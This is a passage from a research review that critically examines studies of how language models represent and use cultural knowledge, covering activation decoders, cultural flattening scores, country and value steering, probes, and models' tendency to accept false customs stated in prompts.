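Azerbaijan also comes late in the Gemma and Ministral models, as do Peru, Nepal and Iran on the CANDLE questions. So countries mentioned less often in English text tend to appear later in the descriptions, and in fewer of them. In Llama, the decoder named Spain in 53% of layers and Algeria in only 7%. An early first appearance doesn't guarantee a high share of layers. The decoder named the United States in only 38% of layers on BLEnD, compared with 58% on CANDLE.

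Part of Algeria's delay could follow from its low share alone, because if only a few layers name a country, the first of them will tend to come late. Suppose the decoder can name a country in any of $n$ layers, with the same probability $p$ in each. In traces that name the country at least once, the average position of the first mention is

$$\frac{1}{p} - \frac{n(1-p)^n}{1-(1-p)^n}$$

If naming becomes possible for both countries at layer 12 in Llama, 20 layers remain, and the shares above give $p \approx 0.60$ for the United States and $p \approx 0.11$ for Algeria. The first mention would then come at layer 12.7 on average for the United States and 17.9 for Algeria. This rough calculation accounts for about five layers of the gap of nearly nine between the two countries.

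The share may be low because the models represent only vaguely what is Algerian. The decoder's frequent wrong answers for Algeria include Morocco, North Africa and the Middle East. This explanation would fit the finding by Eriksson and colleagues that no model reproduced the differences in everyday norms between Algeria and Saudi Arabia. But the decoder is a copy of the target, so it would have the same weakness and could write "North Africa" even if the target's states clearly indicated Algeria.

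### The flattening score in the 2025 versions

The 2025 versions of the paper used a method called Culturescope, which is unrelated to the question set of nearly the same name. The target model first answered a question, such as where Greeks like to go on holiday. Yu and colleagues added up the hidden states of the nouns and verbs in its answer and replaced one token in a new prompt with the sum. The new prompt asked for a list of cultural items, which the same model wrote without any extra training. A filter then removed items unrelated to the question, such as "Samsung" in the Greek example.

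They used these lists to measure "cultural flattening", a model's tendency to blur distinct cultures into dominant ones. For each item $k$ and culture $y$, they compared the number of mentions $g_{k,y}$ with the number $E_{k,y}$ expected if every culture mentioned the item equally often:

$$X_{k,y} = \frac{\max(0,\; g_{k,y} - E_{k,y})^2}{E_{k,y}}$$

The flattening score from culture $t$ to culture $s$ is the sum of $X_{k,t}$ over all items with $X_{k,s}$ above zero. Suppose mahjong appears 20 times in all, 12 times for China and 3 times for South Korea, and each country accounts for a tenth of all items. The expected number is 2 for both, so mahjong scores $10^2/2 = 50$ for China and $1^2/2 = 0.5$ for South Korea. Because both scores are above zero, mahjong adds 50 to the flattening score from China to South Korea and 0.5 to the score from South Korea to China. If it had appeared only twice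 for South Korea, it would have added nothing to the score from China to South Korea.

The strongest links included those from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. Yu and colleagues treated such links as signs of possible flattening, but the score can't distinguish a model's confusion from what the cultures share. Iranians and Azerbaijanis both celebrate Nowruz, the spring new year, and a model that has learned this should mention it for both.

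The 2025 versions also reported a bias towards Western cultures, based partly on models' preference for answers from "high-resource" cultures when they chose a wrong option. In Llama this preference was tiny, at 19% against 18% for an average other wrong option. The high-resource group also included Algeria, China and Iran, because Yu and colleagues sorted countries by their most widely spoken language. The CulTrace results suggest language is a poor guide, since Algeria comes very late even though Arabic is a major language.

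CulTrace improves on Culturescope in two ways. It reads hidden states from before the answer, whereas Culturescope's list of Greek islands may only reflect the word "Zakynthos" in an answer the model had already written. It also uses a trained decoder, and training makes a big difference. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had several decoders answer questions about short texts from a single hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained method behind Culturescope scored 0.02 on the gist of the text and 0.04 on details. A decoder trained with the LatentQA method scored 0.42 and 0.53, but still got many answers wrong.

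### Where "Japan" comes from

Yu and colleagues also reported that the wrong culture the decoder named most often was Japan for Llama, the United States for Gemma and the Inuit for Ministral. These could be called the models' default cultures, though in a different sense from the earlier sections, because every question here names a country. They also differ from defaults that researchers measure by how far naming a country moves the hidden state.

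Some of these cultures are hard to explain as steps in the target's processing. For Gemma, the Maasai of Kenya and Tanzania are among the five most common wrong cultures for all ten countries in BLEnD, and the most common one for the United States. For Ministral, the Inuit are the most common wrong culture for every country except South Korea. It is hard to see why a question about American school lunches would lead a model to represent the Maasai. The decoders may have picked up these names from their shared training data, which researchers could check by counting how often the names occur there.

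Japan is a harder case. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) found that models' ordinary answers to open cultural questions also lean towards Japan. Llama's hidden states may therefore really represent Japanese snacks when it processes the Korean question. But the decoder started as a copy of Llama, so it probably has the same leaning and could name Japan whenever it can't read the country from the hidden states.

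In one of several checks, Yu and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, and the resulting descriptions were less similar in meaning to the model's answers. In another, they used science questions. For a question about controlling mosquitoes, none of the 34 descriptions of Gemma's layers mentions a culture, and most are generic remarks about choosing the best option. One mentions thermodynamics, which is unrelated to the question. The last recommends letting the population grow without constraints, although Gemma's answer was to increase the mosquitoes' mortality rate.

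These checks make it unlikely that the decoder writes about cultures whatever it receives, but they don't show what it does when it can detect that a question is about a custom but not yet which country it concerns. That is when it seems most likely to name the wrong culture. A better check would use the same questions about snacks and sports with the country removed. If the decoder still wrote "Japan" just as often in the early layers, the Japanese step in the Korean trace would not be evidence of how the target processes Korea.

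### How far to trust a decoder

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a decoder's answers come from what the target model has learned or from what the decoder itself has learned. The first test used simple facts, such as a country's currency. A LatentQA decoder reading Llama's hidden states was right 64% of the time, and so was an ordinary copy of Llama that read only the text. The decoder could therefore have recovered the country's name from the hidden states and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

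A result from Yu and colleagues supports this explanation. They tested their decoders on similar facts, and for each target the accuracy varied by less than 0.03 between layers. The first layer has done very little processing, so a decoder that can name a currency almost as well from that layer's states as from later ones probably doesn't get the currency from the target. In the cultural traces, the decoder may similarly read "snack" and "Korea" and then produce the answer on its own. Because the decoder is a copy of the target, its answer would often match the target's.

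Li and colleagues then trained a Llama model, the target, on biographies of invented people. When a person's country fitted their name, the decoder identified the country from the target's hidden states 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the countries among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the decoder's answers matched the original, stereotypical countries better than the ones the target had learned. This is a serious problem for using a decoder to identify cultures, because it seems to output the likely culture rather than the one in the target's training.

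The decoder may not be the only reason for the poor result. In a related test with at most ten possible countries, a linear probe identified the right one only 18% of the time, so the hidden states may have contained little information for a decoder to read. CulTrace also has an easier task, because its questions state the country.

A decoder can also miss a concept that is present in the hidden states and write only a close associate, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out. "Japan" could therefore be a poor reading of a state that already indicates Korea. *Activation Oracles* (2025) adds that researchers had tested earlier decoders only on tasks close to their training, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still names generalisation as a challenge for LatentQA. Generalisation matters here because questions about snacks in Korea are quite different from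 the persona instructions in LatentQA's training data.

Researchers could make the readings more reliable by giving the decoder a list of countries to score. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested candidate scoring with four decoders that had to find a secret word in a model's hidden states. Scoring each candidate was more accurate than the other methods with every decoder, and it gave the best measure of confidence. For CulTrace, the scores would show whether Korea was a close second when the decoder wrote "Japan", or whether Algeria's score was rising toward Morocco's long before the decoder first mentioned Algeria.

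A decoder built on a different model would help separate the target's biases from the decoder's. When Li and colleagues used a Ministral decoder to read Llama, the decoder's accuracy on currencies dropped from 79% to 0%. Zhao and colleagues had more success with a method that first reconstructs the text from the hidden state and then has another model answer questions from the reconstruction. With a small Qwen model reading Llama, the method scored 0.62 on both gist and details. It also lets researchers check whether the country appeared in the reconstruction or only in the answer.

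### Resolving a culture or looking up a fact

Even if the order of topic, culture and answer is real, it may have nothing to do with culture. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) blocked attention between tokens to trace how models complete simple facts. Early layers add many associated facts to the hidden state at the subject's name. Then information about the relation, such as "currency", reaches the token where the model makes its prediction. Information from the subject follows, and attention extracts the matching fact. In the Korean question, "snack" is the relation and "South Korea" is the subject, so ordinary factual recall would produce the same order.

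This also explains why the culture appears only in the middle layers even though the question names it. CulTrace takes its readings at the instruction, and information about the country has to reach the instruction from earlier tokens. That information is available at the country's name in much earlier layers, which may be why Zou and colleagues damaged Llama most when they removed culture features at layer 4.

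Japan could also appear in a plain lookup. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, respond mainly to the relation rather than the subject. They promote many possible answers of the right type, including wrong ones. In the Korean question, such heads could bring up well-known snacks from several countries. If Japanese snacks were among them, a decoder might well mention Japan even though the model had not compared the two cultures.

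A simple control would be to trace questions such as "What is the capital of South Korea?" If these questions go through the same stages, and the delay for Algeria is just as long, CulTrace has measured how models retrieve facts about countries. If the delay appears only for questions about customs, it is more likely to reflect what the models have learned about Algerian culture.

CulTrace can't provide evidence of separation, because all its questions name the country. The stages occur in the same order for both question sets, but this doesn't meet the generality test, since two questions can go through the same stages without sharing any representation of Korea. None of the questions contains a false custom to check. To test for use, researchers would have to change the hidden states at the layer where "Japan" appears. If the model still answered with the same Korean snack after they removed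 the information about Japan, it didn't need that step to reach its answer.

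## Steering a model towards a culture or a value

In 2026 one group of researchers steered a model towards countries, and another steered models towards values such as secularism. Steering towards a country worked well for questions about names and cities and less well for questions about customs. In a third study, steering had very little effect on moral choices. Steering towards one value also shifted another, but this probably reflects the steering directions more than what the models have learned.

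### When only the language hints at the country

Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers "orange", but it answers "green" if the question mentions Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues use this example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* to introduce the explicit-implicit localisation gap, where a model answers for the right country when the prompt names it, but often fails to when only the prompt's language hints at it.

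They measured the gap with questions that offer two answers, usually one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. Some ask for the user's most likely name or city. Others concern customs, such as the most common alcoholic drink "around here" (rakı or whiskey). In the explicit version, the question is in English and begins with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". In the implicit version, it is in Turkish and names no country. The gap is the difference in accuracy:

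$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{English, country named}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{local language, no country}}$$

In a further version, the prompt names the user's language but not the country.

| Model | Country named | No country | Gap | Language named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.8% | 55.5% | 34.3 | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 84.9% | 54.3% | 30.6 | 60.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1% | 60.4% | 27.7 | 83.8% |
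| Gemma 2 27B | 87.8% | 72.7% | 15.1 | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0% | 73.9% | 14.1 | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.2% | 77.6% | 11.6 | 88.5% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 76.3% | 69.7% | 6.6 | 83.4% |

These models all date from 2024. When the gap is averaged country by country, it is larger for some of them, such as 35 points for Gemma 2 9B. Aya's gap on Bengali questions is 68 points.

When no country was named, the small Llama models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Gemma 2 9B chose the American answer to only 52% of English questions that named no country. A model with a strong American default would have chosen it far more often, so Gemma seems to have had no firm default for where the user lived. Veselovsky and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as falling back on English-centred answers.

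That may be a reasonable response to an ambiguous question. A French speaker could live in Senegal, and a Bengali speaker in India. GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions when they gave no context, and refusing is arguably the best answer to "In which city do I most likely live?" *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues) uses 2,156 questions in 12 languages on topics such as laws, dates and measurements, where a wrong assumption about the country matters more.

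The gap is still good evidence that models have cultural knowledge they don't use. Putting a single word such as "baklava" or "lira" before the question cut Gemma 2 9B's average gap from 35 points to 16. "Lira" contains no information about what people in Turkey drink, so the model must already have learned that. A single word is a cleaner hint than the definitions Guo and colleagues supplied, which contained part of the answer. However, "lira" and "rakı" often appear in the same texts, so a word association would be enough to produce the improvement.

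### One direction for names, cities and customs

Veselovsky and colleagues found a steering direction for Turkey in Gemma 2 9B by asking the same questions with and without "I live in Turkey". They averaged the hidden states at the last token for each set of prompts and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this direction while the model generated its answer made local answers more common, mainly when added between layers 19 and 28 of 42. Directions from English prompts also worked on prompts in other languages, and subtracting them made American answers more common.

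They also built directions from the name questions alone and applied them to the other questions. The last column shows how much these directions recovered of the difference between giving the model no help and naming the country.

| Questions | No help | Steering, names only | Country named | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 46.6% | 89.6% | 100% | 81% |
| Names | 55.2% | 77.1% | 91.4% | 60% |
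| CulturalBench | 74.2% | 79.8% | 88.2% | 40% |
| Customs, written by a model | 48.4% | 62.4% | 84.4% | 39% |

A direction that comes from names like Sergey and Bill also affects answers about food and festivals, but only about half as much as it affects answers about cities. The gain on CulturalBench is small enough to be due to chance.

Because one option was always American, a direction could succeed just by steering the model away from that option. To test this, the researchers gave the model five options, one from each country. On average, it chose the right one 29% of the time without help, 54% with the country's own direction and 87% when the prompt named the country. With a "universal" direction, the average of the directions for the other four countries, it was right 44% of the time. The steering scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best layer and strength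 for each country.

The universal direction gives the study's most informative result. For Turkish questions, it is derived from Bangladesh, France, Russia and the United States, so it can't contain any facts about Turkey. Yet it raised accuracy on those questions from 29% to 44%. The most likely explanation is that it makes the model answer for the place the language suggests, using facts the model learned in training. Across the five countries, the universal direction raises accuracy by 15 points, compared with 25 for a country's own direction.

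### A grasp of Turkey or a switch for Turkish facts

Nearly all of these results would make sense if steering activated a store of facts about a culture. Steering would then work best on names and cities, which are closely tied to a place, and a word like "lira" could have the same effect. This explanation also fits the account by Bigelow and colleagues, in which steering changes only the model's starting assumption.

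Gemma's longer answers suggest that steering towards a country isn't very precise. When the researchers asked for a traditional dance and steered towards Turkey, the model described the dabke, which it correctly placed in the Levant. Steering towards Bangladesh produced bharatanatyam, a dance from southern India. When they asked for a local recipe, steering towards Turkey produced a Syrian dip, and steering towards Russia produced a borscht that the model called Ukrainian. These are single samples, but questions with one option per country would hide such errors, because Syria and India are not among the options.

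The stored cultural knowledge also includes stereotypes. For example, steering towards France produced references to the cancan. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated steered stories as the more stereotypical ones less often than stories from prompts that named the country, except in French. Stories written with no country in the prompt were the least stereotypical, but they contained less about the culture.

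Naming the country makes a model's writing more uniform, which an abstract of the paper calls a "fundamental trade-off" between accuracy and diversity. For each of 24 writing tasks, the researchers generated 30 texts and measured how similar they were. In Gemma 2 9B, the average similarity was 0.331 with no country, 0.372 with the country named and 0.338 with steering. Some of this advantage is expected, because steering also had a smaller effect on accuracy. But steering recovered about half of the accuracy gap on the two-option questions with about a sixth of the loss in variety caused by naming the country, so on this measure it seems to lose less variety for the accuracy it gains.

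Steering also lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2 to 4 points. It lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, by 8 to 11 points. The largest drops were on topics such as superstitions, misinformation and the paranormal, while answers about health and economics changed little.

These tasks can't detect a deeper grasp of Turkish culture, but the results don't rule one out, because a model that had one would also need some way to use it. A better test would apply the direction built from Turkish names while the model responds to dilemmas about religion, authority or trust. If the model's choices moved towards those of Turkish survey respondents, the direction would be linked to more than a list of names, dishes and festivals.

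### Pushing on one axis and moving the other

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, began with values instead of countries. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write dilemmas based on the ten survey questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's two axes, and kept 600. In one, a company wants to replace religious holidays with days that employees choose themselves, and the model must support or oppose the change. The score is the probability of the secular option relative to the traditional one:

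$$P = \frac{e^{z_{\text{secular}}}}{e^{z_{\text{secular}}} + e^{z_{\text{traditional}}}}$$

Each $z$ is the model's score for that option's letter. The dilemmas for the other axis work the same way, with self-expression values in place of secular ones and survival values in place of traditional ones.

To check the dilemmas, the researchers gave some of them to 65 people in Vietnam along with the original survey questions. They report that the two sets of answers were significantly correlated for six of the ten topics. The correlation was positive for five of these but negative for trust, so the check clearly supports the dilemmas on only five topics.

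For each axis, they took the difference of means between hidden states for a dilemma followed by one option and the same dilemma followed by the other. No prompt named a country. They then steered three small models and compared the movement along the intended axis with the movement along the other:

$$E = \frac{|\Delta d_{\text{unintended}}|}{|\Delta d_{\text{intended}}|}$$

The ratio was 0.72 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.77 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.81 for Qwen3 4B, so steering a model one unit along one axis also moves it about three quarters of a unit along the other. Dang and colleagues point out that the axes are also correlated across countries in human surveys, at 0.474, and suggest that the coupling in the models mirrors a real social pattern.

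### Have the models learned how values hang together?

If they have, a push towards self-expression should also move a model towards secular values, because the two tend to be correlated across countries. The ratio can't show this because it ignores signs, so a model that became more traditional would have the same ratio as one that became more secular by the same amount.

The size of the shift doesn't match the surveys well either. If both axes have the same spread, a correlation of 0.474 means that a country one unit further towards self-expression is on average 0.47 units more secular. The models moved considerably more than that. The survey correlation also allows exceptions such as Russia, which is fairly secular but places a high priority on survival. A model that understood these values should be able to represent that combination.

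More detailed results are evidence against a learned connection between the two axes. When steered weakly towards self-expression, Llama moved towards survival in family, workplace and legal dilemmas. Qwen moved towards self-expression in workplace dilemmas and towards survival in legal ones, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out. Gemma moved 2.3 units towards traditional values in legal dilemmas. If steering fails to move a model along the intended axis, or moves it the opposite way, the effect on the other axis is weak evidence of how the model connects the two.

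A simpler explanation is that both directions contain the same confound, such as a general preference for permissive answers. This preference would affect both axes because one includes views on abortion and the other includes views on homosexuality. Steering along either axis moved the models along nearly the same curve, as we would expect if the two directions were similar.

Steering could also move the models along both axes by making them less confident. Without steering, their choices lean towards both secular values and self-expression, so anything that brings those choices closer to 50:50 would move them back along both axes. This would explain why Llama moved the wrong way, but it can't be the whole explanation, because reversing the steering also reversed the movement.

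Researchers could separate these explanations by removing from the self-expression direction $v_X$ whatever it shares with the secular direction $v_Y$:

$$v_X' = v_X - \frac{v_X^\top v_Y}{v_Y^\top v_Y}\,v_Y$$

If steering with $v_X'$ moved only self-expression, the original direction was impure. If it still moved both, later layers of the model would be connecting them. The ten survey topics would then allow a stricter test. If a model had learned how people's values are related, steering it on the importance of God should change its answers on abortion a lot, and its other answers in proportion to how strongly those topics correlate with the importance of God among people. Until someone runs these tests, impure directions are the better explanation.

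### Why 96.7% accuracy can mean little

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) looked for values inside models by training probes on dilemmas for two similar axes, one from sacred to secular and one from obedient to emancipative. The probes predicted a model's choice from its hidden states. On the second axis, the probe for Gemma 2 9B was 96.7% accurate.

But Gemma chose the same side in 90% of these dilemmas, so always guessing that side, without using the hidden states, would get 54 of the 60 right. The probe got 58 right, only four more, and the researchers had picked the best of the model's 42 layers. The probe for the Russian model T-lite on the sacred-secular axis is much more informative. Its accuracy was 93.3%, compared with 53.3% for always guessing the more common choice.

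Even that probe may have detected that the model was about to choose the second option, rather than a value. The order of the options was fixed, and the secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 dilemmas where a simple word-based method could identify the sides. In Gemma, the probe for the emancipative axis worked best at layer 40 of 42, by which point the answer is largely determined. Patching changed between half and all of the models' choices, but in three of the four models it worked as well at the first layer, before the model had done any real processing. Didenko and colleagues caution that the probes don't prove that these signals control the models' ordinary answers.

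Their tests of 20 models' answers also make it doubtful that a model has one fixed position on each axis. Models chose the secular or emancipative side 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf. The dilemmas differed between the two roles, which may explain some of the gap.

### Steering by country that changed little

Veselovsky and colleagues steered models on questions with factual or at least typical answers. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, tested moral preferences instead. In each question, a self-driving car must spare one of two groups, such as the young or the old. The researchers used the model's choices to measure six preferences, which they compared with those of people in 20 countries. Their method, DISCA, combines the model's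 answers under four personas based on each country's survey data with a running average of its earlier decisions. The table shows the distance between Phi-4's preferences and people's, where lower is better.

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| No help | 0.454 |
| Description of the country's values in the prompt | 0.452 |
| Activation steering | 0.430 |
| Lower confidence, no information about the country | 0.381 |
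| Several personas in one prompt | 0.364 |
| DISCA | 0.346 |

Steering reduced the distance by only 5%. Making the model less confident reduced it by 16%, even though the adjustment was the same for every country. The researchers divided the difference between the model's scores for the two options by eight, which brings every choice closer to 50:50. They chose eight using the human answers, so the comparison with steering isn't fair, but dividing by three would still have reduced the distance more than steering did. A study that reports smaller distances after steering therefore needs to show that the model did more than become less confident.

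Steering with the wrong country would be another useful control. Dao-Sy and colleagues did something similar with DISCA. Using a random or very different country's profile made the distance only 0.001 to 0.003 worse in one Qwen model and about 0.02 worse in a larger one, so most of the improvement evidently didn't depend on which country the personas came from.

Naming a country also did little in the study by Dang and colleagues. Telling a model that it was someone born and living in Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam brought its choices clearly closer to that country's position in only one of 12 model-country combinations. Adding value steering and a detailed profile worked in nearly every case, but the profiles list typical survey answers, and the researchers tuned the steering strength to bring the model close to the country's real position. The profiles also contain apparent errors. They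 describe the typical Dane as "Not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "Not at all happy", although both countries usually score high in happiness surveys, so someone may have reversed the scale.

Across these studies, information about the country affects answers about cities most, answers about customs less, and moral choices hardly at all. The type of question can't be the whole explanation, because Al Ghussin and colleagues tested steering with language vectors on everyday facts and it also helped little. The studies also use different models and different ways of building directions. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if steering mostly makes facts about a place easier to retrieve. Daryani and colleagues found that much larger models predict a country's survey answers fairly well, so a model may be able to describe a country's values without acting on them when it plays the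 role of a resident.

### What steering shows on the four tests

Neither steering study passes the separation test. The country directions come from comparing prompts that name a country with prompts that don't, so the name may account for the difference. The value directions involve no country names, but they don't distinguish between countries either.

The directions for countries generalize better than anything in the earlier sections. A direction built from names also works on cities and, to a lesser extent, customs, and English directions work in other languages. But the country directions haven't been linked to values. The coupling between the two value axes would be relevant if it reflected a learned connection, but impure directions explain it at least as well.

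Steering towards a country also gives the best evidence so far that models use their representations of countries. It shifts answers in the direction expected for that country, and more of them are correct. The drop in TruthfulQA scores shows that steering affects other behaviour too. The evidence that models use these representations for values and moral choices is weak.

No study here tested steered models on false customs. The TruthfulQA result is a reason to do so: if steering makes a model worse at rejecting popular misconceptions, it might also make the model worse at rejecting false claims about the culture it is steered towards.

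## What a model does when told a false custom

A model passes the checking test if it reads that Indonesians open gifts immediately and still advises the host in Jakarta to wait. Arif and colleagues tested three open models on thousands of false customs like this one. The models usually repeated them as fact, even when they gave the right advice in response to a prompt without the false custom. The researchers then trained two versions of each model. The two versions of Llama gave the right advice about equally often when a prompt named only the country, but one rejected 6% of the false customs and the other rejected 85%.

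### Eight prompts for every custom

The question set, CultureLens, has 9,261 records from 75 countries. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro extracted each custom from the Cultural Atlas, then wrote a scene that doesn't mention the country, a sentence that contradicts the custom, and two answer choices. About a third of the records also have a sentence about a value, such as the importance of not harming or offending others.

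Arif and colleagues combined these pieces into eight prompts per custom. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B answered each prompt by choosing between the two answers and, separately, by writing advice. Two other language models judged whether the written advice matched the documented custom, without seeing which extra information the prompt had contained. Three people labelled a sample of the advice and agreed with each judge about 86% of the time. The table gives the share of written advice that matched the custom.

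| Information added to the scene | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Value | 64.3% | 60.8% | 75.1% |
| True custom | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| Country and value | 75.9% | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| Country and true custom | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country, value and true custom | 93.2% | 91.8% | 98.1% |
| Country and false custom | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

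The models chose the right answer 76% to 87% of the time when the prompt named only the country, well above their scores for written advice, which often left the custom out. When asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths and museums but not the documented custom of spending time with family. When the prompt added the relevant value, Gemma put visiting family first.

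Naming the country also made the models more likely to accept a true custom. Gemma called the question a trick when told only that people point with their chins, but accepted the same statement once the prompt mentioned Samoa.

Adding a false custom to the prompt lowered scores by 32 to 47 points compared with naming the country alone, and left them below the scores for prompts with no extra information. When choosing between two answers, the models were right 29% to 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But the choice task included an instruction to use any cultural context in the prompt, so the models were partly following instructions. The written advice is better evidence because its prompts had no such instruction.

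The models also followed false customs in different ways. Llama wrote that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden, but called it impolite there after reading the false claim. It sometimes made up reasons, such as that Spanish men avoid left-handed handshakes because they consider the left hand unclean. Qwen instead cited the prompt as its source in 12 of 15 sampled answers, and in one it wrote that the prompt "explicitly overrides this general cultural norm". This is a reasonable reading, because the false custom appears in the prompt as a plain statement alongside the description of the scene. Qwen's 42.9% may therefore understate how often it can recognise a false custom.

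### An American default and a map of countries

To see what the models assume when a prompt names no country, Arif and colleagues measured how far naming one moves the hidden state just before the answer:

$$\sigma = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{country}} - h_{\text{none}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{none}} \rVert}$$

Of the 75 countries, the United States shifted the state least in all three models. Its shift was about half the average for countries outside the English-speaking group in Llama and Gemma, and about three quarters of that average in Qwen. Countries with larger shifts tended to gain more from being named, with correlations of 0.56 in Llama, 0.49 in Gemma and 0.65 in Qwen.

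A common name like "the United States" might change the model's internal state less because it is common, but that wouldn't easily explain why smaller changes go with better advice. The advice is also consistent with the model defaulting to the customs of English-speaking countries. When no country was named, it matched the customs of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries.

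The researchers then averaged each model's hidden states by country, using prompts that named the country. For 43 countries, they compared the distances between these averages with distances in the World Values Survey, based on 33 questions and the two Inglehart–Welzel axes. They repeated the comparison after removing the part of each set of distances that geography could predict.

| Correlation with survey distances | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
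|---|---|---|---|
| All differences | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| After removing geography | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

This appears to link the models' states to values and to support both separation and generality, but each country has its own scenes. If the scenes for two countries often concern religion or the authority of elders, the countries' averages will be close whether or not the model has linked the two. The control for geography doesn't remove this effect, or the effects of a shared language or religion. Repeating the comparison with prompts that leave out the country would show how much the scenes contribute.

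A later result has the same problem. Adding a false custom barely changed Llama's distances between countries (the correlation was 0.96), so Arif and colleagues infer that Llama keeps its picture of each country. But the scenes also stayed the same, which might have kept the distances similar even if that picture had changed.

### Predicting the answer before the first word

Arif and colleagues count a model as resisting when its advice matches the true custom despite the false claim. They trained linear probes to predict resistance from the hidden state just before the answer. Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a record where the model resists above one from the same country where it doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

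| Input to the classifier | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the full prompt | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| State with only the country | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| State with only the false custom | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| State with both | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The hidden states predict resistance much better than the words of the prompt. Most of the improvement appears once the model has read the false custom, even when the prompt doesn't name the country. Naming the country adds 0.05 to 0.07, which is less than expected if the models decided by comparing the claim with what they had learned about the country. The probes also worked about as well on records where the model gave the right advice when given only the country, so they weren't just detecting whether the model had learned the custom.

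To look for such a comparison directly, the researchers isolated what the hidden state contains only when the country and a custom $n$ appear together:

$$I^{n} = h_{\text{country}+n} - h_{\text{country}} - h_{n} + h_{\text{none}}$$

If the effects of the country and the custom simply added up, $I^n$ would be zero. The researchers calculated $I^n$ for the true and the false version of each custom, and took the average difference between the two as a direction. The conflict signal is how far a state extends along this direction. The researchers found the direction without using the models' answers, so it is less likely than a probe to pick up whatever happens to predict those answers.

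The signal predicted resistance only slightly better than chance in Llama and Gemma (0.58 in both) but clearly in Qwen (0.73). Qwen also resisted more in countries where the signal was stronger, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 75 countries, compared with 0.28 and 0.31 for the other two. All three models register some difference between a custom that fits the country and one that doesn't, but only Qwen's advice seems to depend much on that difference.

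Models also resisted false claims more for countries that shifted the hidden state in a distinctive direction. The correlation was 0.43 for Llama, 0.46 for Gemma and 0.68 for Qwen, and it stayed above 0.35 after the researchers accounted for how well each model knew the country's customs. A model may reject a false claim more easily when it represents the country as unlike others, though in Llama and Gemma the pattern appeared mainly in the middle layers.

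### How the false custom reaches the answer

A false custom can influence the advice only if attention carries information from it to the tokens of the answer. Arif and colleagues blocked this path by setting the attention weights to zero:

$$\alpha^{(\ell)}_{t \to s} = 0$$

Here $s$ is any token of the false custom, $t$ is any token after the user's message, and $\ell$ is any blocked layer. The false custom stayed in the prompt, but the model could not use it directly in those layers when generating its answer.

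Blocking every layer raised Llama's resistance from 18% to 58% and Gemma's from 14% to 67%, about the same as when the prompt contained no claim. Most of this effect came from a few middle layers. Blocking only layers 12 to 15 raised Llama's resistance to 47%, and blocking only layers 18 to 23 raised Gemma's to 59%. Blocking the same number of later layers made almost no difference. In Llama, eight of the 128 attention heads in the middle layers accounted for nearly the whole effect, but the best eight in Gemma accounted for only about a fifth.

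Most of Qwen's layers don't have attention weights that can be blocked, so the researchers instead replaced the hidden states over the false custom with the average state of the scene. Resistance rose from 47% to 77% when they did this after layer 24 of 64, but only to 55% when they did it after layer 36.

All three models processed true and false customs at the same depth. Arif and colleagues see this as a sign that the models do little to check a claim. Stronger evidence is that the conflict signal hardly predicts what Llama and Gemma advise. The shared depth is weaker evidence because people also read true and false sentences in a guidebook the same way, and they have to read a claim before they can check it.

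The researchers also split the records by whether the model gave the right advice when the prompt named only the country.

| Share resisting the false custom | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the country alone, no blocking | 25.5% | 17.6% |
| Right from the country alone, middle layers blocked | 66.0% | 73.2% |
| Right from the country alone, all layers blocked | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| Wrong from the country alone, no blocking | 7.3% | 7.0% |
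| Wrong from the country alone, all layers blocked | 13.9% | 25.8% |

The researchers conclude that the false custom overrides the model's knowledge without removing it. This is surely right, but the figures for blocking all layers add little evidence. When the answer can't draw on the claim in any layer, the model is left with almost the same prompt that the researchers used to sort the records, so it should give the right advice on most of the records it had already got right. The result for the middle layers is more informative, because the answer could still draw on the claim in every other layer.

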